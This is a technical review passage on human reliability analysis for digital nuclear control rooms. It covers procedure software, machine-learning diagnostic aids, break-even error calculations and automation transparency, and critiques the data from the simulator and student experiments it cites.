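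HuREX includes 11 runs of a tube rupture with the procedure system failed, but the published error counts pool these runs with the rest, so they do not show whether the crews made more errors or took longer. Separate counts would be useful. At about 270 primitive tasks per run, the 11 runs would contain about 3,000 tasks and, at the average digital error rate, about 17 errors. If losing the support doubled the error rate, as EMBRACE's lower weight implies, there would be about 33. That difference should be large enough to see, though the failed system would also have changed how long the crews took.

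The delay from switching to paper belongs in the time part of the calculation. In the feedwater example, two extra minutes more than tripled the probability of running out of time. A crew could easily spend that long finding the paper procedure and the right step in it.

The risk from losing the system depends on how often it is lost during accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew fails in 5.3 percent of accidents with the system working and in 15 percent without it. If the system fails independently in one accident out of 1,000, the crew's overall failure rate barely changes. If the accident itself disables the system in one case out of five, for instance through a shared power supply, the overall rate rises to 7.2 percent. An average failure rate for the software would not reveal this second case.

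### The tube rupture in a factorial experiment

Researchers have also run experiments on the tube rupture with failed radiation indicators, using an APR1400 simulator. *An Empirical Approach to the Relationship between Performance Shaping Factors and Operator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2016) reported 24 runs by four crews. *An Experimental Analysis on Relationship between PSFs and Operator Performances* (Park, 2019) expanded this to 36 runs by six crews of three licensed operators.

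The experiment varied three PIFs: experience, urgency and task complexity. Half of the crews were licensed for the APR1400, while the others were licensed for different pressurized-water reactors and received an extra day of training. Each crew handled six accidents, covering two levels of urgency and three of complexity. The middle level of complexity was an ordinary accident with failed radiation indicators.

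Experience with the APR1400 had the clearest effect. Crews licensed for it completed instructions faster, started the cooldown sooner, made fewer errors and reported lower workload than the other crews. The two groups had careers of similar length, averaging 14 and 12 years, so they differed mainly in their familiarity with this type of plant. However, each group had only three crews, so one unusual crew could strongly affect the results.

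Urgency had no significant effect on anything measured. Complexity did not significantly affect errors or time, but crews performed more secondary tasks, such as opening and arranging screens, when the radiation indicators had failed. They also rated their situation awareness higher in those accidents, which is surprising because they had less information. Across all runs, crews that performed more secondary tasks tended to rate their awareness lower, so the extra tasks do not explain the higher ratings.

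Park's experiment does not show that failed indicators leave error rates unchanged, because it counted errors as departures from the procedure. If a step depends on the radiation level and the dead detectors read normal, a crew that follows the branch for normal radiation has made no error, even though it is heading for the wrong procedure. The runs also ended only when the crew reached the cooldown step. Because all the crews used the same digital control room, the experiment cannot show whether the procedure software helped or hindered them.

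### When the procedure and the screen disagree

A correct procedure and a readable display can still mislead an operator when used together. In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 59 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. In one event, an operator took the symbol "O" on an isolation valve to mean closed when it meant open, and carried out the wrong step. In another, the procedure used an outdated equipment name, and the operator had to search among similar-looking cabinets.

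Two analysts classified the reports independently and then resolved their disagreements.

| | Procedure problem | No procedure problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface problem | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| No interface problem | 27 | 10 | 37 |
| Total | 46 | 13 | 59 |

Procedure problems occurred in 86 percent of events with an interface problem and 73 percent of those without one. The odds ratio is 2.35, which the abstract presents as interface problems more than doubling the likelihood of a procedural deviation. But the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.24), and the probability is only 1.2 times as high. The abstract also gives 42.6 percent as the share of all events that involved interface problems, but that is the share for the less serious class of event only. The share for all 59 events is 37 percent.

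A more basic limitation of the sample is that every report describes something that went wrong, so the data cannot show how often operators used the same screens and procedures successfully. Xiao and colleagues also trained a model to predict which events involved a procedure problem. It was right 68 percent of the time, but always answering "yes" would have been right 78 percent of the time, so the model's ranking of causes deserves little weight.

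In a follow-up test, six graduate students made 518 checks of plant readings on screens with deliberately confusing names and layouts. They made 22 errors (4.2 percent), and in six of these they mixed up similar names. The test had no comparison group using clearer screens, so it cannot show how many of the errors the confusing design caused.

The individual cases are still useful to an analyst. EMBRACE rates the interface and the procedure separately, so a reviewer could approve each one and miss a name that differs between them. This mismatch matters more in a Type 2 procedure because the software needs to link each instruction to the correct instrument. If it links a step to the wrong generator's level, the live value and the evaluated step both look normal to the crew.

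### Procedures that adapt to the crew

An adaptive procedure changes how much it automates according to the plant's condition or the operator's workload. It might run a long routine sequence by itself and hand control back when a reading looks abnormal. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this could keep operators more involved than a fixed division of work would, but their discussion paper includes no experiment, and they treat the benefit as a hypothesis.

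They describe early observations of a simple adaptive system at the Halden research laboratory in Norway. In the first set, operators received a short introduction and a paper copy of the procedure. Most first checked the software against the paper, then put the paper aside once the software had behaved as expected. In the second set, a group of operators first got to know the system together. None of them used the paper when they later worked with the system individually.

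Fernandes and colleagues interpret the difference as trust developing faster in the second group, though they note that they did not set out to measure trust. An operator's checking can decline quickly, so an HRA analyst who watched only the first session would probably give too much credit for checking.

Adaptive procedures also make the human failure event harder to define, because the operator may have to close a valve in one accident while the software closes it in another. An analyst could model each handover as a separate version of the accident, but the number of versions grows quickly. Fernandes and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how much situation awareness an operator loses by monitoring steps instead of performing them, so the analyst would also lack an error probability for each version.

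### From an evaluated step to a learned recommendation

Software that chooses a procedure comes closer to diagnosis than software that evaluates one step. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) lists procedure selection among the typical functions of computerized procedure systems. Since the late 1990s, the four French N4 reactors have had a system that selects the emergency procedure based on the plant's condition.

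According to a 2000 account of the N4 system, summarized by Fernandes and colleagues, crews had difficulty understanding the system's logic and tended to accept its recommendation when in doubt. But during an incident at the Civaux 1 reactor in May 1998, operators decided to take actions that the current procedure did not call for, and they lost time by working outside the system. Crews can therefore rely too much or too little on the same software, even if it does not use machine learning.

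Departing from the software's instructions is not always an error, either. In another Halden study of complex emergencies, 67 percent of the actions that crews deliberately took outside the current procedure step had positive consequences. An analyst assessing an advisor would need to separate justified rejections from harmful ones, because counting every departure as an error would make a crew that blindly followed bad advice look perfectly reliable.

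As in the AP1000 results, operators who routinely check a machine-learning advisor can probably still miss a wrong output that matches what they expect. The remedies carry over less well. When a Type 2 procedure marks a step as satisfied, an operator can read the condition, find the instrument and repeat the comparison. If the software fails, the paper procedure contains the same logic. A learned diagnosis has no written condition or paper equivalent, so the crew has to make its own diagnosis from the plant readings. That takes longer than checking a step, and the crew may have had less practice at it since it began using the advisor.

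The two kinds of software also differ in authority, since plants expect operators to follow approved procedures, whereas an advisor only recommends. In the tube rupture, the procedure might evaluate secondary radiation as normal and point to an ordinary coolant leak, while the advisor correctly ranks a ruptured tube as the most likely cause. A crew that follows the procedure would then reject the better diagnosis. If the plant has no rule for resolving such a conflict, the analyst has to estimate which source each crew will believe, and the existing procedure data give no basis for that estimate.

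## Diagnostic aids and diagnosis error

To judge whether a diagnostic aid would help, an analyst needs the probability that a crew misdiagnoses the accident in each of three cases: without the aid, with the aid when it is right, and with the aid when it is wrong. HuREX recorded only 12 diagnoses, so analysts have mostly taken the first probability from older models, and the other two are harder to find.

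### Estimating diagnosis error without an aid

One long-established approach estimates the probability of diagnosis error from the time available. THERP includes a time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that operators have not correctly diagnosed an event a given number of minutes after noticing that something is wrong. If the crew has 20 minutes, the analyst reads the probability at 20 minutes, along with its upper and lower bounds.

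Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs*, updated this curve for digital control rooms. They started with THERP's values and adjusted them using failures in full-scope simulators, with nine Korean crews and 14 crews at Halden. They defined diagnosis broadly, as everything from noticing the problem to deciding what to do, which gave them 18 human failure events to analyze.

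In several events, no crew failed. For these, the researchers chose the error probability p that would give m crews an even chance of having no failures:

(1 − p)^m = 0.5

For nine crews, p is 0.074. This value mostly reflects the small number of crews, since nine crews would give the same result on a task that nobody would ever fail.

The updated curve gives a median error probability of 0.055 at 12 minutes, 0.023 at 20, 0.014 at 25 and 0.00068 at 32. The 21-fold drop in the last seven minutes seems implausibly sudden for a change in crew performance, and it occurs where the updated values stop being higher than THERP's. An analyst who credited an aid with saving those seven minutes could claim that it prevents 95 percent of misdiagnoses, without accounting for the aid giving wrong advice.

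The simulator counts also show that available time alone explains little. In each of three pairs of events, both events allowed the same amount of time but had opposite results.

| Time available (minutes) | Crews that failed, first event | Crews that failed, second event | Updated median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0.099 |
| 32 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.00068 |
| 100 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0.000068 |

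The curve describes ordinary conditions, and the analyst is supposed to adjust it with weights for factors such as teamwork, training and stress. But Kim and colleagues list only four weights for times between 20 and 40 minutes, and their product is just 66. Applying all four at 32 minutes gives an error probability of 0.045, far below the seven failures in ten in the simulator. Neither the time nor the weights account for whatever misled crews in that event.

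Cause-based decision trees start from the reasons for a misdiagnosis. Arigi and Kim adapted them to the APR1400 in *Analysis of Diagnosis Errors for the APR1400 Main Control Rooms* (2020). They used a separate tree for each of four ways a diagnosis can go wrong: missing an alarm, misreading or misinterpreting information, selecting the wrong information, and starting an inappropriate action. They removed a question about whether an alarm is on a front or back panel, because APR1400 operators can see every alarm from their seats, and added one about whether the operator has to choose among several screen pages.

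The decision tree for misinterpreting information fits the tube rupture with failed radiation detectors because it branches on whether all the cues match the procedure's description, and in this case they do not. If the procedure does not warn of the difference, the error probability is 0.01 for a crew with specific training on it, 0.1 for a crew with only general training and 1 for a crew with neither. The estimated probability of a diagnosis error therefore depends almost entirely on how the analyst rates the training.

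Arigi and Kim acknowledge that their branch values come from THERP or other data for analog control rooms. They suggest replacing these values with HuREX data and, as an example, multiplying selection error probabilities by 1.2 to 1.8 depending on how many screen-handling tasks the operator has. Even the highest multiplier would raise the largest selection error probability in the tree only from 0.007 to 0.013. This correction is small compared with the hundredfold range for misleading cues, where HuREX is least useful.

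### A network model of an advisory system

Lee, Kim and Seong (2007), in *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, tried to calculate what an aid does to these probabilities. Their advisory system supports each of the four stages of thinking in ATHEANA:

- digital indicators for monitoring and detection
- a fault diagnosis system for situation assessment
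- a computer-based procedure for response planning
- an operation validation system, which warns the operator about an unsuitable action, for response implementation

The accident resembles the running example. A steam generator tube ruptures while all the pressurizer pressure sensors have failed from a common cause, so the plant does not trip the reactor or start safety injection automatically. The operator has to trip the reactor by hand and then isolate the damaged steam generator.

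The model is a Bayesian network with four possible plant states (normal operation, a loss of coolant, a tube rupture and a steam line break) and 15 indicators, each of which can rise, fall or stay the same. Before looking at anything, the operator in the model gives each accident a probability of 0.0001. After seeing a reading y, the operator revises the probability of each state x by Bayes' rule:

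P(x given y) = P(y given x) × P(x) / [sum of P(y given x′) × P(x′) over all four states x′]

The operator also allows for a 0.001 chance that any sensor has failed. A skilled operator without aids assigns a probability of 0.9925 to the tube rupture, which leaves a diagnosis error of 0.0075. This operator is an ideal reasoner who knows how every indicator should respond and weighs all 15 of them. The network does not represent anchoring on an early explanation, so real crews would probably do worse.

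THERP supplies the error probabilities for reading indicators, skipping procedure steps and choosing the wrong switch. For a long procedure, the probability of omitting a step is 0.01 without a way to check off steps and 0.003 with one. Combining the 0.01 with the diagnosis error of 0.0075 gives 0.0174, which matches the published probability that an unaided operator fails to trip the reactor. More than half of that probability therefore comes from omitted steps rather than diagnosis.

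The inputs for the diagnostic aid itself are assumptions. Lee and colleagues had no reliability data for the fault diagnosis and validation systems, so they tried 95, 99 and 99.9 percent for both. They also assumed how often the operator and the aids would correct each other:

| Assumed correction | Skilled operator | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps a correct diagnosis when the aid is wrong (q) | 50% | 30% |
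| Operator abandons a wrong diagnosis when the aid is right (r) | 50% | 30% |
| Operator heeds a warning about a wrong action (s) | 70% | 50% |

If b is the probability that the operator's own diagnosis is correct and f is the probability that the aid's is, the chance of ending with the right diagnosis is:

P(correct) = b × [f + (1 − f) × q] + (1 − b) × f × r

The first term covers operators who were right from the start, and the second covers those whom the aid corrected. When q and r are both 50 percent, the aid improves the diagnosis only if it is wrong less often than the operator. For this unusually capable operator, the aid would have to be right more than 99.2 percent of the time.

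The table shows the published failure probabilities for a skilled operator at each assumed reliability.

| Task | Aids | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip the reactor | None | 0.0174 | 0.0174 | 0.0174 |
| | Fault diagnosis only | 0.0140 | 0.0166 | 0.0292 |
| | Computer-based procedure only | 0.0139 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |
| | All aids | 0.0050 | 0.0095 | 0.0195 |
| Isolate the generator | None | 0.0228 | 0.0228 | 0.0228 |
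| | Fault diagnosis only | 0.0179 | 0.0206 | 0.0303 |
| | Computer-based procedure only | 0.0179 | 0.0179 | 0.0179 |
| | All aids | 0.0067 | 0.0112 | 0.0212 |

When the fault diagnosis system is 99.9 percent accurate, the full set of aids cuts both failure probabilities by about 71 percent. At 95 percent accuracy, the full set makes failure more likely in three of the four combinations of task and skill, the exception being a skilled operator isolating the generator. Even in that case, the computer-based procedure alone gives a lower failure probability than all the aids together. At this accuracy, the fault diagnosis system can cancel much of the benefit of the other aids, and a study that tested only the full set could miss this.

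The exact values deserve less weight than their direction. Entering the stated rates in the formula and adding the omission error gives about 0.038 for the diagnosis system alone at 95 percent. The published value is 0.029, so the network probably includes relationships that the formula leaves out. The model has only one operator and gives the diagnosis system the same reliability whether or not the sensors have failed. Lee and colleagues tested no operators; they describe their work as a feasibility study and call for experiments with people.

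### Machine-learning diagnosis and its display

Most research on machine-learning diagnosis for nuclear plants uses classification, in which a model matches a pattern of readings to a fault on a fixed list. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, report that these models are generally highly accurate for the faults on their lists, but that researchers have given little attention to how operators would use the results.

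They also give three reasons why a model may do worse in a plant. It may behave unpredictably on events outside its training data, a faulty instrument may disrupt its output, and simulator readings differ from real ones. The third problem can affect the diagnosis of a familiar accident even when every sensor works. The plant could have noisier signals or a slightly different normal pressure, neither of which would be in the training data.

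Cho and Lee work at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) in Korea. Their module covers abnormal events before a reactor trip, when the crew has to choose among many abnormal operating procedures. The screen leads the operator through the diagnosis in this order:

1. the most likely plant state and the number of the matching procedure, in a yellow panel
2. the time left before the reactor trips
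3. a plant diagram colored by how much each system contributed to the diagnosis
4. a true-or-false table of the procedure's entry conditions, with a warning if a signal appears faulty

The operator can select any item to see the underlying readings and trends. Selecting the top diagnosis also opens a list of other candidates with confidence levels, and the rest of the screen updates when the operator chooses one.

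The table of entry conditions is probably the most useful part for catching a wrong diagnosis, because an operator can compare each condition with a reading and a setpoint without knowing how the model works. But the table comes last, and a hurried crew may have opened the suggested procedure before reaching it. The module's designers wanted operators to compare several candidates, but the screen first shows only one, and they have to click to see the others. It would be worth testing whether showing the top two together changes what crews do.

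The signal check could also mislead operators. It shows a warning only when the software finds a fault, so the screen looks the same for healthy detectors as for failed ones that the check has missed. In a small tube leak with failed radiation detectors, a crew could take the absence of a warning as evidence that the normal readings are correct. Cho and Lee have not yet tested the module with operators, but they plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy.

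Classification accuracy measures how often the aid is wrong. An analyst also needs to know how many crews reject a wrong diagnosis or fail to act on a right one, which accuracy does not measure. Other figures for control room software measure different things. For example, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* describes a rule-based system for the first response to a nuclear emergency that removed 95 percent of the operators' tasks in scenario tests. That figure measures work saved, and the remaining 5 percent could still include the step that crews get wrong.

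The same paper also reports 25 percent fewer errors, 25 percent less time and an 18 percent gain in decision accuracy in the student experiment on choosing abnormal operating procedures. Unlike the classification scores, these figures measure human performance.

### The Politecnico di Torino experiments

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of an experiment in which researchers at the Politecnico di Torino and their partners compared paper, screen-based and AI-based guidance in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The researchers divided 92 participants equally into four groups. The participants had an average age of 25 and were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few doctoral candidates and professors.

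| Group | Alarms ranked by priority | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | Paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | Screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | Screen | Yes |

The AI system combines two kinds of model. An influence diagram, which engineers built from expert knowledge, identifies the fault and selects the relevant procedure steps. A reinforcement-learning model, which learned by trial and error on the simulator, suggests an exact setting for a control. If that setting falls outside the range given by the influence diagram, the operator sees only the range.

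Each participant handled three increasingly difficult faults, for 15 to 18 minutes each. In the first, the pressure controller on the methanol tank failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the participant had to switch to a slow backup. The third began with a failed temperature controller and developed into a flood of alarms, with the reactor at risk of overheating.

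The clearest result is that participants without ranked alarms gave significantly lower ratings for help in setting priorities in all three scenarios. For procedures, the group with AI advice and the group with only screen procedures gave similar ratings, averaging 4.26 and 4.23 in the first scenario and 3.10 and 3.32 in the third. These ratings are not enough to support Amazu and colleagues' conclusion that adding AI advice does not disrupt the other support, because each group had only about 20 people and the question covered only the procedures. Because the scenarios came in a fixed order, it is also impossible to tell whether ratings fell in the third because it was harder or because participants were tired.

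*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* compares workload, awareness and performance under screen procedures with and without AI advice. It reports 47 participants in total, but its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

| Measure | Group with AI advice |
|---|---|
| Reaction, response and recovery time | Shorter |
| Accuracy against the expert response | Higher |
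| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Perceived workload | Lower |
| Situation awareness | Lower in the results; higher according to the abstract |
| Consequences for the plant | Nearly the same |

The last row matters most for a risk model. Participants with AI advice acted faster and more accurately, yet their plants ended up in much the same condition as those of participants without it. The reported gain in overall performance adds little, because the researchers graded overall performance by recovery time and so counted speed twice. They also chart the group differences as averages, but the significant results they list are correlations between measures, such as slower recovery among people who reported a heavier task load.

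In the alarm flood, the AI group became less accurate and reported a higher workload. Participants had to change the cooling setting constantly to keep the reactor cool, and they could not follow the suggestions closely while also dealing with alarms. An aid may therefore be hardest to use in the accidents where a crew most wants help.

The abstract is probably wrong about awareness, since the results and discussion sections both report lower awareness for the AI group. But the two groups' awareness tests differed slightly. The researchers questioned participants during each scenario, and those with AI advice had to explain what the system was suggesting as well as what the plant was doing. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) also reports that this group sometimes got its first question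 as early as the second minute, compared with around the sixth for the others. Some of the difference in awareness could come from questioning the AI group sooner, when less had happened.

The observers' notes are more informative about how people used the advice. Several participants did not notice a suggestion immediately, and some skipped important steps while following one. Many preferred the screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realized they had no time to work through a procedure. Participants who followed the procedures and the AI at the same time sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then stopped using the AI.

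Trust questionnaires would have been a poor way to estimate how much participants relied on the AI. One participant followed the procedures instead of the AI's suggestions and failed to control the fault, but gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it successfully.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that designers hold back the AI's suggestion until the operator chooses to see it, and that operators try their own judgment first. This might reduce anchoring, since the operator would already have a diagnosis to compare with the advice. It would also take longer, and some participants used the AI because they were short of time.

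The main limitation for a nuclear analyst is that the researchers treated the AI's control suggestions as the best available response, so disagreeing with the AI counted as human error. The experiment provides some evidence about the effect of good advice on students, but none about how often people accept bad advice.

### How often an aid can be wrong

Suppose that a crew misdiagnoses an accident 3 percent of the time on its own, 0.5 percent of the time when an aid gives the right diagnosis, and 30 percent of the time when it gives a wrong one. These are invented figures, though the first is close to the updated time-reliability curve for a crew with 17 to 20 minutes. If w is the fraction of accidents in which the aid is wrong, the error probability with the aid is:

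P(error) = (1 − w) × 0.005 + w × 0.30

An aid that is wrong 5 percent of the time gives 0.020, a reduction of about a third. Setting the result equal to 0.03 gives the break-even point:

w = (0.03 − 0.005) / (0.30 − 0.005) = 0.085

A diagnostic aid does more harm than good if it is wrong in more than about 8.5 percent of accidents. This break-even point changes substantially when the other figures change.

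| Error without the aid | Error with right advice | Error with wrong advice | Aid does harm if wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 8.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 1.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 32% |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3.6% |
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 26% |
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 5.1% |

A crew that already diagnoses an accident well has little to gain from a diagnostic aid and can tolerate very few wrong diagnoses from it. This explains the severe results in the network model, where a skilled operator is wrong only 0.75 percent of the time, but the assumed correction rates imply an error probability of about 0.5 when the advice is wrong. It also explains why an advisor that was right less than half the time could be justified in the IDHEAS example, where the crew failed almost as often as it succeeded.

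Average results from an experiment cannot replace the separate figures. The 25 percent fall in the student experiment would reduce a 3 percent error rate to 2.25 percent. An aid that was never wrong but helped only slightly could produce this average, and so could the aid in the example above if it were wrong 5.9 percent of the time. The second aid would be dangerous in any accident that it tended to misdiagnose.

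The error probability with wrong advice is probably the easiest of the three to measure, because failures should be common. If 20 crews received a wrong diagnosis and six accepted it, a 95 percent confidence interval for the error probability would run from about 0.12 to 0.54. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even point would lie between 4.7 and 22 percent. That range is still wide, but it would be based on observed crews. Measuring an error probability of 0.005 with right advice would take hundreds of runs.

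### Why test accuracy overstates the benefit

Researchers usually test a diagnostic model on accidents from the same simulator and list of faults that they used to train it. If a model is wrong in 2 percent of those tests, the crew figures from the first example give an error probability of 0.011, and the aid appears to prevent almost two-thirds of misdiagnoses.

If one real accident in ten is unlike anything in the training data, such as two faults at once or a leak that develops unusually slowly, and the model is wrong in 60 percent of these, it would be wrong in 7.8 percent of accidents overall. The error probability would then be 0.028. Nearly all of the apparent benefit would disappear, even though the test result of 98 percent was accurate for the accidents tested.

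This calculation assumes, probably optimistically, that crews are equally good at rejecting wrong advice in both kinds of accident. Operators in a familiar accident have an idea of what should happen next and may notice when the advice does not fit, but in an unfamiliar one they have less to compare it with and more reason to want help. If wrong advice led to misdiagnosis half the time in unfamiliar accidents, the overall error probability would rise to 0.040, higher than with no aid.

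An analyst should therefore ask for accuracy by type of accident. For unfamiliar accidents, the sample does not have to be huge. If a model diagnosed 34 independent cases without a mistake, the analyst could say with 95 percent confidence that it was wrong in fewer than 8.5 percent of such cases. The difficulty is getting independent cases. A simulator can produce a thousand versions of one slow leak in an afternoon, but a model that handles the first will probably handle most of the rest, and the analyst would still learn little about how it handles two faults at once.

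## Automation transparency as a performance-influencing factor

An advisor that is wrong in one accident out of ten does less harm if the crew can tell when it is wrong. Showing the crew more of how the advisor works might help them do this, and some researchers want HRA methods to treat such transparency as a performance-influencing factor (PIF). An analyst would first need evidence that transparency changes error rates and a definition of transparency narrow enough to rate.

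### What transparency means

Automation transparency is the degree to which the interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and how certain its output is. Engineers who work on remote control or computer networks often use "transparency" in nearly the opposite sense. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes "seeing into" automation, which means observing its workings, from "seeing through" it, which means that the operator works as if the automation were not there. This section uses the "seeing into" sense.

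Skraaning and colleagues' main example of seeing-through design is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight control software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb, and neither the training for the new model nor the crew manual mentioned it. In two fatal accidents, faulty sensors triggered the software, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not see. Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that automation should always be visible, and they see little reason to show drivers the workings of electronic stability control, which also operates silently.

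Transparency is easy to confuse with three other properties of an advisor. The examples below are invented.

| Property | What it describes | Example on the advisor's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Whether the crew can see what the advisor is doing, why, and how sure it is | A permanent panel lists the readings in use, marks the radiation detectors as unchecked, and shows every ranked diagnosis with its score |
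| Interface quality | Whether the crew can find, read and operate things easily | Both steam generator levels appear side by side in large type |
| Explanation of a single output | The reasons for one diagnosis | "Coolant leak ranked first: reactor-side pressure falling, steam-line radiation normal" |
| Reliability | How often the advisor is right | "Correct in 22 of 40 simulated ruptures with failed detectors" |

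A screen can be easy to read and still show only the top diagnosis. An explanation makes the advisor more transparent by showing why it reached a diagnosis, but the one in the table does not indicate that the detectors might have failed. Reliability is a property of the model, so reporting it makes the advisor more transparent but does not improve its accuracy.

Skraaning and colleagues distinguish machine learning models that people can interpret directly from opaque models that need a separate technique to explain their outputs afterward. These explanations are simplified and may be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. An analyst would therefore want test results for the explanations as well as for the diagnoses.

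### Three experiments with licensed operators

The most relevant evidence comes from three experiments with licensed nuclear operators, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). The table follows the account in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022).

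| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Automatic control of individual components | An agent that performs a cold startup of the whole plant |
| Extra information in the transparent version | Automatic activity shown beside each component, detailed displays for controllers and programs, spoken and visual messages | Two separate displays with the current step, alerts, planned actions and past activity |
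| Task performance | Faster responses to upsets, better detection of deviations, more goals achieved | No gain in goals achieved; poorer detection of deviations and fewer checks of system information |
| Situation awareness | No change in experiment 1; better in experiment 2 | No change |
| Workload | Lower | No change |

In the second experiment, operators rated their own awareness higher when spoken messages told them what equipment had failed and why. Messages that described only the automation's behavior did not have this effect. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that the rating scale may measure confidence instead of awareness. The spoken explanations could have made operators feel better informed without improving their understanding of the plant.

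In the third experiment, operators without the extra displays had to infer what the agent was doing from plant readings. The operators who had them did no better overall and noticed fewer deviations. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that watching both the plant and the agent was too much work, or that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant. The type of automation and the placement of the information both differed from the earlier experiments, so the experiment cannot show which was responsible.

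Skraaning and Jamieson recommend caution in extending the principle to agents. A diagnostic advisor falls between the two cases because it deals with the whole plant, as an agent does, but leaves the crew in control of the equipment. The third experiment is a good reason not to assume that another screen about the advisor will help, especially if operators have to look away from the generator levels to read it.

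### Reviews and later studies

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, published up to January 2021. About half concerned military tasks, and Skraaning and Jamieson's was the only nuclear study. Twelve of the experiments used participants who were not experts in the simulated work, usually students or members of the public.

Six of the 17 studies asked people to respond to the automation's proposals, which is close to what a crew does with an advisor. In three of these, greater transparency improved both the acceptance of correct proposals and the rejection of incorrect ones. None of the six found a change in workload. Two studies found faster responses, one found slower responses, and one found no difference. Airline pilots checked the proposed plans less when the system was more transparent. This matters for HRA because less checking saves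 time if the plan is sound but removes a chance of recovery if it is not.

The review counts how many results point in each direction but does not estimate an average effect. Rajabiyazdi, who wrote a 2023 University of Toronto thesis on transparency, combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Another 2023 meta-analysis, by Sargent and others, found more trust, better situation awareness and faster responses with transparency, but also a possible rise in workload that could hurt performance when the automation fails. These findings are compatible because people can respond faster and trust a system more without performing the task better.

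Recent laboratory work is more favorable to transparency. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants managed uninhabited vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. Greater transparency made their decisions faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. Telling participants to slow down and check when their trust was inappropriate did not improve accuracy further. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also found that greater transparency improved accuracy, and they found no advantage in letting people choose how much information to see.

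The average effect of automation transparency may hide large differences between people. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), only participants who scored higher on a measure of attention used the automation more accurately when it was more transparent. If the benefit depends on spare attention, it might also shrink during an alarm flood. The study does not test that, so an analyst should not use results from a quiet scenario to credit transparency in a busy accident.

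### Explanations of machine-learning diagnoses

Shin and Lee's *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* addresses the right problem for a nuclear advisor, which is how operators can judge for themselves when the model is wrong. It uses explainable AI to give them information about how trustworthy a diagnosis is. Experiments with people are needed to test whether crews reject more wrong diagnoses as a result.

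Spacecraft research offers a possible design for such experiments. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan et al., 2025) examined both explanations and the AI's accuracy in anomaly diagnosis. In a later randomized experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan et al., 2026), participants diagnosed simulated anomalies with an AI agent in two sessions, each with a different level of explanation. A nuclear version could give licensed crews the same accident with right or wrong advice at each level of explanation.

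Fluent text may create a new problem by misleading operators when it is wrong. This is the central concern of *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), which compares a language model's explanations of another AI system's behavior with what actually happened. The researchers did not test whether such explanations mislead operators. Earlier research on people accepting incorrect automated recommendations makes this plausible, but it does not provide an error probability for analysts to use.

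### Can HRA use transparency as a factor?

A PIF is usable only if different analysts can assign the same level to the same control room. Transparency does not yet meet this condition. Eight of the 17 reviewed studies used the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which has three levels: basic information about the plan, the reasoning behind it, and its projected results with their uncertainty. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers had assigned similar information to different levels, sometimes within a single interface. Even researchers at the laboratory that created the model had applied it inconsistently.

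Analysts might agree more often if they answered yes-or-no questions about the screen, such as whether it lists the readings the advisor used, marks those that nobody has validated, keeps alternative diagnoses visible, and warns when a case is unlike the training data. They can check each of these features by observation, but each would still need its own evidence of an effect on performance.

The evidence on errors is also incomplete. Skraaning and Jamieson measured detection and response time with licensed operators. The studies of automated proposals measured how often people made the right choice, mostly with participants who were not licensed operators. To set a weight for transparency, an analyst needs misdiagnosis rates at each level of transparency, reported separately for right and wrong advice.

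Double counting is the remaining problem, because the existing methods already cover parts of transparency.

| Method | Closest existing factor | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| IDHEAS | Transparency of systems and instrumentation, with weights of 2 for understanding when behavior or failure modes are opaque | Opacity in decisionmaking; degrees of transparency |
| EMBRACE | Complex human–machine interface; support function of computer-based procedure | Whether the crew can see the reasons for a diagnosis |
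| CREAM | Adequacy of man-machine interface and operational support | Any effect on interpretation, where the weight is always 1 |

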